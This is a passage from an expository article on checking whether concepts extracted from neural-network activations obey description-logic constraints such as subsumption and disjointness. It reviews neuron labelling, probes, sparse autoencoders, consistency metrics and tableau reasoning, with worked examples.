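# Checking whether a model's internal concepts obey the logical constraints people expect

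## What would it mean for a model's concepts to obey logic?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and researchers have learned to match some of those numbers with concepts that people recognize, such as "dog", "wheel" or "past tense". People expect these concepts to follow rules, for example that every dog is an animal and that nothing is both an animal and a vehicle. Researchers can test whether the concepts inside a network follow the same rules. They can state the question precisely using description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes and the relations between them.

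Suppose two detectors read the internal numbers of an image network, one labeled "dog" and the other "animal", and each outputs yes or no. On a photograph of a terrier, the "dog" detector outputs yes and the "animal" detector outputs no. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) gives this pattern as an example of a logical inconsistency in current systems.

There may be very little wrong. The network may still classify the terrier correctly, since its final answer need not depend on whatever the "animal" detector measures. The cut-off above which that detector counts as firing may be too high. Or the detector may respond to something narrower than its label, such as large animals in open country, which would exclude a terrier on a sofa. The network may also never have formed a general animal concept, because its training task only required it to identify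 breeds. The two readings look the same whether the cut-off needs a small adjustment or the concept is missing, which would be a serious finding.

### Reading concepts out of a network

Each unit, or neuron, in a network takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to it. The result is the unit's *activation* for a given input. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand activations per input, which can be pictured as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. An *extracted concept*, such as either of the two detectors above, is a function of these activations that people have given a readable name. Researchers usually build extracted concepts from single neurons, directions in the activation space, or features learned by a second network.

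The smallest part of a network that can stand for a concept is one neuron. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the best-known method for finding such neurons, the network dissection of Bau and colleagues. People outline a concept, such as the head of a bird, in many images. The researchers then record where in each image a given filter, a unit that scans the whole image and so has one activation per position, is strongly active. They divide the area where the outline and activity overlap by the total area the two cover. If this ratio, computed over the whole dataset, passes a threshold, the filter counts as a "head" detector. Mu and Andreas got a closer fit by allowing descriptions with a logical form, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) applied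 a method that describes hidden neurons in description logic.

Many concepts are represented across a whole layer rather than by a single neuron. To find one, a researcher collects examples with and without the concept, records the layer's activations on both, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe separates them with a flat boundary in activation space, and the vector perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues used a direction for "stripes" to test whether nudging an image's activations along it raises the network's score for "zebra". In language models, researchers have trained probes for the length or tense of a sentence. Lee and colleagues warn that because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

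A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples at the start. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is zero or positive. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models such as Pythia-70M. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then scaled it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active on any one token (a word or piece of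 a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Another, in a smaller dictionary, responded to monuments and popular tourist attractions.

If the "dog" direction can also carry the animal part of the signal, the total sparsity penalty is lower when the "animal" feature stays off. The general feature then fails to activate on exactly the inputs that the specific one covers, which researchers call *feature absorption*. So the pattern in the terrier case can come from the dictionary even if nothing is wrong with the network. The dictionary's reconstruction is also incomplete. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, it explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured.

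### Description logic from the beginning

Description logics date from the mid-1980s and underlie OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. Most are decidable fragments of first-order logic, as Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) explain in *A Description Logic Primer*. In a decidable logic, a program can always determine in finite time whether one statement follows from others.

The vocabulary has three kinds of names. *Individuals* are single things, such as a dog named rex. *Classes* are sets of things, such as Dog. (Logicians often call classes "concepts", a usage that has nothing to do with neural networks.) *Roles* are relations between two things. For example, contains(photo1, rex) means that the photograph photo1 contains Rex. Connectives build new classes out of old ones. The five below make up the basic description logic, called ALC, which Sarker, Xie and colleagues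 (2017) used in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*.

| Symbol | Reading | Example | Members of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊓ | and | Dog ⊓ Animal | things that are both dogs and animals |
| ⊔ | or | Dog ⊔ Cat | things that are dogs or cats |
| ¬ | not | ¬Animal | everything that is not an animal |
| ∃ | some | ∃contains.Dog | things that contain at least one dog |
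| ∀ | all | ∀contains.Dog | things that contain nothing except dogs |

In the last row, ∀contains.Dog includes empty photographs because they contain nothing that isn't a dog. Krötzsch and colleagues note that people often forget this. Two special classes complete the notation. Everything is a member of ⊤, and nothing is a member of ⊥.

Statements come in two main groups. The *TBox* holds axioms about classes, such as "every dog is a mammal", and the *ABox* holds assertions about individuals, such as Dog(rex). *An Introduction to Description Logic*, by Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, compares the TBox to a database's schema and the ABox to its data. An *ontology* is a set of axioms about how the classes in a domain are related.

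An *interpretation*, written I, determines whether each axiom is true or false. It consists of a domain of things and a record of which things belong to which class, which pairs of things stand in which role, and which thing each individual name refers to. Cᴵ is the set of things that belong to class C under I. An interpretation in which every axiom of an ontology is true is called a *model* of that ontology, a sense of the word unrelated to AI models.

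- *Subsumption*, C ⊑ D: every member of C is also a member of D, so Cᴵ is a subset of Dᴵ. An ontology entails C ⊑ D if this holds in every one of its models.
- *Disjointness*, C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥: the two classes can have no member in common, so Cᴵ and Dᴵ never overlap. One can equally write C ⊑ ¬D.
- *Satisfiability*: C is satisfiable with respect to an ontology if at least one model of the ontology gives C a member.

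The conclusions that follow from an ontology don't depend on what its concepts are named. If someone replaced "Dog" with "Toaster" throughout, the same conclusions would follow with the new word in them. Logic can therefore test how extracted concepts relate to one another, but it can't directly confirm that a detector labeled "dog" is about dogs.

### A small ontology, and a network held up against it

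Four axioms are enough to show how a check works:

1. Dog ⊑ Mammal
2. Mammal ⊑ Animal
3. Dog ⊓ Cat ⊑ ⊥
4. Animal ⊓ Vehicle ⊑ ⊥

The axioms entail more than they state. Axioms 1 and 2 together give Dog ⊑ Animal, and with axiom 4 it follows that no dog is a vehicle, so the class Dog ⊓ Vehicle is unsatisfiable. Cat ⊓ Vehicle is satisfiable, because no axiom places cats among the animals. Any reader would assume that cats are animals without noticing, but since the axioms don't include this fact, a pair of detectors that fired for "cat" and "vehicle" on the same kitten would break no rule here.

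An ontology can also be faulty in itself. If someone added Dog ⊑ Vehicle, Dog could have no members. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) calls an ontology with such an unsatisfiable class *incoherent*. The ontology would still have models, in which there are no dogs. Adding the assertion Dog(rex) would rule out those models too, making the ontology *inconsistent*.

We can check a network against the four axioms by taking a set of inputs as the domain and letting each class contain the inputs on which the detector of that name fires. The network and its detectors then define an interpretation, and the concepts obey logic exactly when that interpretation is a model of the ontology. For example, the inputs might be six invented photographs, five of a terrier and one of a kitten.

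| Photograph | Detectors that fire | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier on a sofa | Dog, Mammal, Animal | none |
| Terrier in a coat | Dog, Mammal | 2 |
| Terrier in a bath | Dog, Animal | 1 |
| Terrier in a van | Dog, Mammal, Animal, Vehicle | 4 |
| Terrier at night | none | none |
| Kitten | Cat, Vehicle | none |

The terrier in a coat is the example from the beginning, with one more detector reading added. Whenever "dog" fires without "animal", axiom 1 or axiom 2 has failed, and the "mammal" detector shows which one. The terrier at night violates no axiom, although every detector that should fire has missed it. All four axioms hold when no detector fires, so a network can score perfectly on rules like these by detecting nothing.

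The terrier in a van is a harder case. Each detector is right, since the picture shows a dog and a vehicle, but axiom 4 still fails because it is applied to the whole photograph rather than to the objects in it. Sarker and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each image as one individual and each object in it as another, with a role "contains" between them. ∃contains.Dog ⊑ ∃contains.Animal then still follows from the ontology, while ∃contains.Dog ⊓ ∃contains.Vehicle is satisfiable. Subsumption carries over from objects to whole images, but disjointness does not. Testing an exclusion rule therefore requires detectors that work on single objects or regions, or pictures with one object each.

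Description logic makes the *open-world assumption*, which treats whatever an ontology leaves unstated as unknown, not false. Given the four axioms and the assertion Dog(photo2), a reasoner (a program that works out what an ontology entails) will report no error and will conclude Animal(photo2). Krötzsch and colleagues warn that people very often mistake axioms for database constraints, which would raise an error here because Animal(photo2) is missing. The reasoner will find a conflict only if someone also asserts ¬Animal(photo2), which means deciding that a detector that doesn't fire is answering "no".

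That decision can be mistaken. In one of their experiments Sarker and colleagues looked for a class that would separate pictures of markets from pictures of warehouses and workrooms, and the program DL-Learner proposed ∃contains.SentientAgent, roughly "someone is in it". One of the warehouse pictures in fact showed a man driving a forklift, but the annotations they used did not include him. The rule worked on the data only because a missing record counted as an absent man. A detector's silence is a record of the same doubtful kind, all the more so when it comes from a score just under a cut-off. (Whether a score should be cut into yes and no at all, or treated as a degree of membership, is a problem in its own right.)

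### Why anyone would check

If every detector fired on exactly the things its name covers, the interpretation would match the real classes, and any axiom true of those classes would hold in it. So if a true axiom fails, and the individuals are set up properly, at least one detector is wrong about that input. The main attraction of logical checks is that they can reveal such errors without the labelled examples needed to measure a detector's accuracy. For example, a program can search any number of unlabelled pictures for those where the "dog" detector fires but the "animal" detector doesn't.

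The most interesting possible fault is that a concept doesn't match its name. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, from an SAE trained on CLIP, a network that places images and text in one shared space. A single general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look nothing alike. They attribute this to CLIP's training on language, where all these things share the word "pool". If someone had looked only at the swimming pools and named the feature "body of water", the first picture of a billiard table would have exposed the mistake by violating an axiom that no billiard table is a body of water.

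In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry that accuracy figures can conceal how a network groups concepts. A network might, for instance, group men and women by their hair before it groups them as persons. In a tree they extracted from the image side of the network SigLIP, birds and deer sat together under a node whose closest dictionary name was "avifaunal" ("of birds"). Such a network may still tell birds from deer easily, but a system that relied on its grouping to decide what counts as a bird would inherit the error.

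Obeying logic also matters in practice, because some systems let a user correct a prediction by switching a concept off. If "dog" does not depend on "animal" in such a system, switching off "animal" leaves "dog" active, as Uyterlinde and colleagues point out, and the correction is incomplete.

### The evidence so far comes from single rules

No established method carries out the whole audit, from activations through named concepts to an ontology with hierarchy, exclusions and roles. Most of the evidence concerns one rule at a time, and usually the same one: a specific concept should bring its general concept with it. For a specific concept C and a general concept D, Uyterlinde and colleagues measure

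consistency = 1 − (inputs where C fires and D is silent) / (inputs where C fires)

and pool the counts over many pairs. In the invented photographs "dog" fires four times and "animal" is silent on one of those, so consistency is 0.75. Grandien and colleagues use the same quantity for each pair, in the form of a conditional probability: how often the general feature is active, given that the specific one is.

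Uyterlinde and colleagues tested a standard system that scores each concept by how similar its description is to the image in CLIP's shared space. They used pairs of specific and general concepts, such as "school" and "building", which they validated against WordNet, a lexical database. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, consistency was 0.63 at their loosest setting and 0.08 at their strictest, where far fewer concepts counted as active. On ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. Their own method, which represents general concepts as regions that enclose the specific ones, scored higher throughout but also fell steeply, from 0.84 to 0.17 on SUN397.

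At the strictest setting on SUN397, the general concept did not fire in 92% of the cases where the specific one did. The network was the same at every setting, and only the cut-off changed. A stricter cut-off plausibly causes more violations because a picture of a school resembles the word "school" more than the word "building", so it removes the general concept first. We can learn little about a network from a violation rate without knowing the cut-off.

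The rule being tested is also sometimes looser than subsumption. In the running example of Grandien and colleagues, "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is. A racket is not a kind of tennis, so no careful ontology would contain TennisRacket ⊑ Tennis. Their rule is that a picture with the specific feature should also show evidence of the general theme, which is reasonable to expect of an SAE. Their finding that absorption systematically damages such hierarchies is relevant to subsumptions like Dog ⊑ Animal, but it does not automatically apply to them.

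Researchers have given exclusion rules less attention. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) explains how to verify formally that a prediction of "black wings" always rules out "white wings". This is possible because the system, unlike an ordinary network, makes its predictions through explicit logical rules that a verification program can read.

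A few projects use more of description logic, but each lacks something needed to test whether a network's internal concepts obey logical constraints. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, built classifiers whose predictions respect an ontology, for example one in which no artist is a music label, but the constraint applies to the outputs and not to concepts inside the network. *OCCAM* (2026) used the reasoner HermiT to check the consistency of an ontology built from experiments on an image classifier. However, it treats the classifier as a black box, and the check was a minor part of an analysis that relied mainly on other evidence. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes hidden neurons in terms of tags for sound clips, but its ontology has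 no hierarchy of classes, so there is no rule of the form Dog ⊑ Animal to test the neurons against.

Lee and colleagues describe work by Ribeiro and Leite that is perhaps the closest in structure. Ribeiro and Leite trained probes to find concepts such as LongTrain and FreightTrain in a network's activations, then passed the results to a set of axioms. One axiom states that a long train that is also a freight train is a LongFreightTrain. They used it to draw a conclusion because they wanted to explain the network's output. With a separate probe for LongFreightTrain, the same axiom would serve as a test.

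## How do activations get names a reasoner can use?

A reasoner works on class names, but a network produces only numbers, so researchers must match activations to classes before they can test any axiom. They can start from a neuron and search for a class that describes the inputs it responds to. They can also start from a class and either train a detector for it or take a direction from a text encoder. Either way, the name is a hypothesis about what the activations track, and it has an error rate.

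### Searching an ontology for a neuron's name

*Concept induction* is a search for a class expression that separates two groups of individuals. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and an ontology K in which all of them appear as individuals. An ideal answer is an expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N,

where K ⊨ E(p) means that K entails that p is a member of E. The condition on N only requires K to fail to entail E(n), so a picture whose crosswalk nobody annotated counts as a picture without one, just as the unrecorded forklift driver counted as absent.

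To name a neuron, researchers let P be the inputs that activate it strongly and N the inputs that barely activate it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of such an experiment in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They trained ResNet50V2, a standard image network, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper. It classified about 86% of the validation pictures correctly. They fed it 1,370 pictures from ADE20K, a collection whose objects people have outlined and named, and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its dense layer, near the output. For each neuron, P held the pictures that reached at least 80% of its maximum activation, and N held those that reached at most 20%.

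Their ontology linked each picture to the objects in it, and the objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They matched an annotated object to a class only if the two names were spelled the same. The hierarchy was the only background knowledge, and it had no disjointness axioms. Names drawn from it can be used to test subsumption, but anyone testing exclusion rules would have to write those rules first.

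The size of the hierarchy also dictated the search program. DL-Learner, which Sarker and colleagues had used, could take over two hours for a single run where the job might need thousands, according to the group's first paper, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*. They used ECII instead, a heuristic program that runs ten to a hundred times faster. ECII returns a list of expressions ranked by coverage, which is the share of examples that an expression puts on the correct side:

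coverage(E) = (positives that K places in E + negatives that K does not place in E) / (all examples)

Neuron 1 is the group's running example. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), its maximum activation is 10.90. Positive pictures activate it to at least 80% of that maximum (8.72), and negative ones to at most 20% (2.18). ECII's best answer was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The third-ranked answer, "bushes, bush", names a very different concept but scored almost the same, at 0.993.

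The expressions also need care before a reasoner can use them. One result in the first paper was ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed), which Dalal and colleagues read as the presence of a table and a bed. Taken literally, it describes a picture containing a single object that is both. The correct expression for their reading is ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed. If an ontology declared tables and beds disjoint, the original expression would be unsatisfiable, and a reasoner would conclude that no picture could fit the neuron's label. The problem extends beyond this example, since 12 of the 20 neurons whose labels the group later confirmed on new pictures have pairs as labels, such as "road, car" and "teapot, saucepan".

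### Testing the names on new pictures

A label may fit the pictures it came from but no others, so Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label, collected up to 200 pictures, and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures they ran activated the neuron, regardless of how often other pictures also activated it. For neuron 1, 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) activated it.

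Of the 64 neurons, 14 never activated. Among the other 50, 20 had their label confirmed. Two of these shared the label "skyscraper", so there were 19 distinct labels. The remaining target pictures were used for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks pictures by activation and checks whether the target pictures rank higher than chance would explain. Of the 20 neurons, only neuron 0, labeled "building", failed the test.

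The threshold for counting a neuron as "activated" was lower than some of the group's own descriptions suggest. The 2023 account says the 165 crosswalk pictures reached 80% of the neuron's maximum, and several later table captions repeat that definition. But the results for the held-out pictures are incompatible with it. Of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures, 43 activated neuron 1, with a mean activation of 4.17. If all 43 had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the mean would have been at least about 8. A later analysis by the same group reports matching percentages for activation above zero, which is consistent with the lower mean. A confirmed label therefore means that most target pictures produce some activation, possibly very little.

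Coverage was a poor predictor of which labels would hold up on new pictures. It was above 0.96 for every active neuron, including the 30 whose labels failed. For neuron 60, the label "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated the neuron. Coverage is probably this high because few pictures activate a neuron strongly, so the negatives dominate the score. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, an expression that fits no picture scores 0.98.

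The confirmed neurons also activated on many pictures that didn't match their labels. The share of non-target pictures that activated them ranged from 16% for "open fireplace, coffee table" to 85% for "central reservation" (the strip that divides a road). The crosswalk neuron activated on 29% of pictures found under other labels, many of which showed other parts of roads. Most of the crosswalk pictures it missed were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

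Two replications suggest that the labelling itself is reproducible. Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, automated the procedure, trained the classifier on different targets and got comparable results. Sen Sarma, Ereshi Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, used a different scene collection, SUN2012, and a different network, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. Non-target rates ranged from 23% to 78%, but they define that measure differently, so the range is not strictly comparable.

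The second replication also shows that it can be hard to get one detector per class, because six of its confirmed neurons share the label "snowy mountain". An auditor could count the concept as present when any of the six fires, which would produce more false alarms, or only when all six fire, which would miss more snowy mountains. The ontology doesn't specify which rule to use, and the choice affects which axioms appear to fail.

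### Higher cut-offs and groups of neurons

Counting only stronger activations removes many false alarms. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found that the central-reservation neuron responded to 85% of non-target pictures with a cut-off of zero. That share fell to 58% when the cut-off was 20% of the neuron's maximum activation, to 20% when it was 40% of the maximum, and to 3% when it was 60%.

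A higher cut-off also makes neurons miss more pictures that contain the target concept. The published table gives the share of target pictures that activate each neuron only for a cut-off of zero, but the crosswalk neuron gives an idea of the effect. Its median activation on the held-out crosswalk pictures was 4.13, and 40% of its maximum is 4.36. At that 40% cut-off, it would respond to only 1.5% of non-target pictures but miss at least half of the crosswalk pictures.

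Requiring several neurons to fire together can greatly reduce false alarms while still detecting most examples of a concept. One skyscraper neuron responded to 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures. When Dalal and colleagues required four neurons with related labels to be active at once, the figures were 81% and 13%. This supports their view that a network spreads information over groups of neurons, and suggests that a single neuron is often the wrong thing to name.

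They call the non-target rate an "error margin" and mistakenly treat it as the chance that a detection is wrong, which also depends on how common the concept is. Their buffet neuron fires above the 20% cut-off on about 12% of pictures without a buffet. If 10 out of 1,000 pictures showed a buffet, the neuron would fire on at most those 10 and on about 123 of the others, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

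Error rates measured on one collection of pictures may not carry over to another. Dalal and colleagues compared their Google figures with results on 1,050 ADE20K pictures, after paying people to fill in missing annotations. At the 20% cut-off, the non-target rate for "building" fell from 12% on Google to 5% on ADE20K, but the rate for "buffet" rose from 12% to 26%, and for "crosswalk" from 7% to 16%. They concluded that the Google estimates hold or improve on ADE20K. But only 72 of their 132 individual comparisons were significant, and their combined test included only those 72, which makes its favourable result much less informative.

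### Starting from the class instead

The train probes that Lee and colleagues describe come from de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021). They wrote the ontology first and then trained a small classifier, called a *mapping network*, for each class. It takes activations from the main network and outputs whether the picture belongs to the class. Some mapping networks were a single neuron, which makes them linear probes, and others had three small layers.

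The three main networks were image classifiers. Each was trained on 25,000 drawings of trains to recognize one type of train, and was about 99% accurate. The ontology defined these types through simpler classes. A passenger car, for instance, is a wagon with at least one circle inside. For each main network, a separate mapping network was trained for each of 11 classes. Each mapping network was trained on 800 labelled pictures, with 200 more used to choose between versions and 1,000 used for testing.

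For the four best relevant classes in each network, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. A class C is relevant to an output O if some set of facts about a train does not entail O alone, but is consistent with C and entails O once C is added. For example, if we know that a train is long and then learn that it has two freight wagons, we can conclude that it is a long freight train. Having two freight wagons is therefore relevant to a network trained to identify long freight trains.

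The mapping networks generally did worse on classes irrelevant to the main network's task, and none of the three main networks yielded a usable detector for open-roofed cars. This is some evidence that the method detects what the main network has encoded rather than learning the class afresh from the picture. The mapping networks also typically beat image classifiers trained from scratch on the same few labelled examples. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also slid a grey square over the drawings, and the output for "passenger car" dropped when the square covered the passenger car. They judged by eye that the response made sense in 94% of the pictures.

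A correlation in the data can make a detector accurate enough on the test set to be named after a concept. "Long train" was irrelevant to the third network's task, yet the researchers could extract it well. Their explanation was that most trains of the type that network identifies are long.

A mapping network can work with a small fraction of the main network's activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite started with more than 10,000 activations per main network and discarded the least useful, which left about 5% on average with similar accuracy. For "war train", four activations were enough for 99.3% accuracy. Each mapping network learns its class separately, so training doesn't force the outputs for related classes to be consistent. An audit could therefore test those outputs against the axioms that connect the classes.

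The setting made the task easier. The researchers drew the trains, labelled every picture with the ontology's own classes, and tested on sets where half the pictures belonged to the class in question. Photographs of scenes come with none of these advantages, and someone has to supply labelled examples for every class in the ontology.

### Names from a text encoder

CLIP and similar networks let anyone build a detector for any phrase without labelling pictures. They represent pictures and phrases in the same space, so the vector for the word "dog" can serve as the dog direction. The weak point is the cut-off, on which the consistency figures of Uyterlinde and colleagues depended heavily.

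An ordinary classifier such as ResNet50V2 has no text encoder, so its activations can't be matched to words directly. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect runs the same pictures through CLIP and gives each neuron the word whose CLIP scores best match its activations. Dalal and colleagues applied it to their network with a list of the 20,000 most common English words. They also gave GPT-4 the object tags of the positive and negative pictures and asked what distinguished the two groups. They then ran the same tests on all three sets of labels.

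GPT-4 had 27 labels confirmed, concept induction 20 and CLIP-Dissect 8. Without duplicates, concept induction had the most, with 19, followed by GPT-4 with 14 and CLIP-Dissect with 5, because GPT-4 called many neurons some version of "street scene" or "living room". But Dalal and colleagues report a survey in which people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than ECII's. A reasoner couldn't use several of CLIP-Dissect's labels as they stand, such as the adjectives "municipal" and "furnished", or "mississauga", which is a Canadian city. Concept induction and mapping networks don't have this problem, because they take their names from an ontology.

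The most useful comparison is between the names given to one neuron. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of target pictures that activated the neuron and the second is the share of other pictures that did.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89%, 29%) | restaurants (32%, 34%) | street scene (92%, 30%) |
| 3 | night table (90%, 57%) | dresser (95%, 66%) | bedroom (98%, 63%) |
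| 18 | slope (92%, 70%) | dining (93%, 74%) | outdoor scenery (92%, 74%) |
| 43 | central reservation (96%, 85%) | highways (100%, 62%) | outdoor urban scene (91%, 58%) |

Every label here except "restaurants" was confirmed and passed the statistical test, so by that standard neuron 18 detects slopes, dining and outdoor scenery. An auditor who called it a dining detector might test whether it ever fires together with a mountain detector. The auditor would find violations that disappear when the neuron is called an outdoor scenery detector, even though the network and its activations are the same.

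The three names for neuron 3 plausibly all refer to the inside of a bedroom, but any ontology would classify them differently. A night table is furniture, for example, while a bedroom is a room. If the neuron really responds to bedrooms, the name "night table" predicts its activations well but leads a reasoner to apply axioms about furniture instead of rooms.

### A broken rule may come from a wrong name

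Even good detectors produce many violations through their errors alone. Suppose a "dog" detector and an "animal" detector are each right on 95% of inputs, with independent errors, and we run them on 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of dogs and 9,000 without any animal. The "dog" detector fires on 950 of the dogs and, wrongly, on 450 other pictures. The "animal" detector does not fire on about 48 of those 950 dogs and, correctly, on about 428 of the 450 others. Roughly 475 of the 1,400 "dog" firings therefore violate Dog ⊑ Animal, for a consistency of 0.66.

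Most of these violations are false "dog" detections on pictures where the "animal" detector correctly found no animal. If both detectors were right 99% of the time, consistency would still be only about 0.91. A consistency in the 0.60s, such as CLIP's at its loosest setting on SUN397, could therefore come from detectors that look excellent on a balanced test set. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the two detectors' errors are independent. If they tended to be wrong on the same pictures, there would be fewer violations even if neither detector were more accurate.

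Names can also make a rule look sound when it has barely been tested. One such rule is the axiom that every skyscraper is a building. In Dalal and colleagues' network, the "building" neuron fired on 89% of building pictures and on 72% of all other pictures. It would therefore agree with the "skyscraper" neuron most of the time even if the network had not learned any relation between the two concepts. A consistency figure means little unless it is compared with how often the detector for the general concept fires overall.

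Exclusion rules are affected in the opposite way. The "skyscraper" neuron and the "shower stall, cistern" neuron fired on 55% and 53% of the pictures that didn't show their targets. If they fired independently, both would be active on about 29% of the pictures that show neither a skyscraper nor a shower.

Repeating a check with another detector for the same class can help show whether a violation comes from a bad name. Concept induction named neuron 20 "fire hydrant", but only 6% of fire-hydrant pictures activated it. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), Dalal, Rayan and colleagues also trained a linear probe for fire hydrants on the whole dense layer, and it correctly classified 92.5% of new pictures. An auditor who relied on neuron 20 would have concluded that the network misses nearly every hydrant, although the layer holds enough information to detect most of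 them. If a violation persists with a neuron, a probe and a text direction, each with a measured error rate on the pictures under test, a bad name becomes a less likely explanation. Nobody has yet run that comparison on a set of axioms.

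## What can a reasoner check, and how?

Once detectors have names, an auditor can apply logic to them in four ways, which differ in the material they need and in what a failure means.

| Check | What goes in | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology check | The human-written axioms alone | Some class can have no members, so the axioms contain a mistake |
| Model checking | The axioms and a table of which detectors fire on which inputs | The table breaks an axiom |
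| Consistency test | The axioms, with each firing added as a fact about an input | The facts and the axioms cannot all be true |
| Merge test | The axioms and rules extracted from the model | The extracted rules leave some class without possible members |

Model checking needs only a program that can search a table, while the other techniques need a reasoner. Researchers developed most of these techniques for other purposes, such as maintaining medical ontologies and validating web data.

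### Checking the ontology first

If the ontology is faulty, a perfectly good network will seem to break rules. Suppose an auditor starts from the four axioms used earlier (1: dogs are mammals; 2: mammals are animals; 3: no dog is a cat; 4: no animal is a vehicle) and adds two more to cover pictures of the Arctic:

5. SledDog ⊑ Dog ⊓ Transport (every sled dog is a dog and a means of transport)
6. Transport ⊑ Vehicle (every means of transport is a vehicle)

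Each looks reasonable alone, but together the six axioms make it impossible for a sled dog to exist.

A reasoner can discover this by trying to build an example and failing. It assumes that the class has a member x and writes down everything the axioms require of x. It stops when it has either a complete example or a *clash*, which means x would have to be both inside and outside the same class. Procedures like this are called *tableau* procedures, and Glimm and Kazakov call them the most popular way of reasoning in description logics in *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics*. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka proposed the first one for ALC in 1991, according to *An Overview of Tableau Algorithms for Description Logics*.

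| Requirement on x | Reason |
|---|---|
| SledDog | starting assumption |
| Dog ⊓ Transport | axiom 5 |
| Dog | first half of the "and" |
| Transport | second half of the "and" |
| Mammal | axiom 1 |
| Animal | axiom 2 |
| Vehicle | axiom 6 |
| ¬Animal ⊔ ¬Vehicle | axiom 4 |

The last line offers a choice, so the reasoner tries both options. If x is not an animal, that clashes with the line "Animal", and if x is not a vehicle, that clashes with "Vehicle". No option is left, so SledDog is unsatisfiable. Had either option run out of rules to apply without a clash, the reasoner would have had its example. (Strictly, every subsumption C ⊑ D is also a choice, because x must be either outside C or inside D. The table leaves out the options that clash immediately.)

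To handle roles, the reasoner creates additional individuals. For example, the class ∃contains.Dog ⊓ ∀contains.Vehicle describes pictures that contain a dog and contain nothing except vehicles. The "some" (∃) makes the reasoner create an individual y that is in the picture and is a dog. The "all" (∀) then makes y a vehicle too, which causes the same clash as for the sled dog.

The same procedure can answer other questions. To find out whether the axioms entail Dog ⊑ Animal, the reasoner checks whether Dog ⊓ ¬Animal can have a member, that is, a dog that is not an animal. If it cannot, the subsumption follows. Glimm and Kazakov prove that four standard problems reduce to one another in this way: whether an ontology is consistent, whether a class is satisfiable, whether one class subsumes another, and whether an individual belongs to a class.

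A reasoner can't find every mistake. Glimm and Kazakov give the example of someone who defines a father as anyone who is male *or* a parent, when they meant "and". The definition isn't contradictory, so the reasoner finds no clash. But it entails that every male is a father, which a person would notice at once in a list of the ontology's consequences. If nobody read the list, a network with perfect detectors would break the axiom on every picture of a childless man.

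### Finding the axioms responsible

Once the auditor knows that SledDog is unsatisfiable, a reasoner can help find what to fix by computing a *justification*, a minimal set of axioms that entails this conclusion. Minimal means that if any axiom is removed from the set, the rest no longer entail the conclusion. The justification here consists of axioms 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Axiom 3, about cats, isn't needed.

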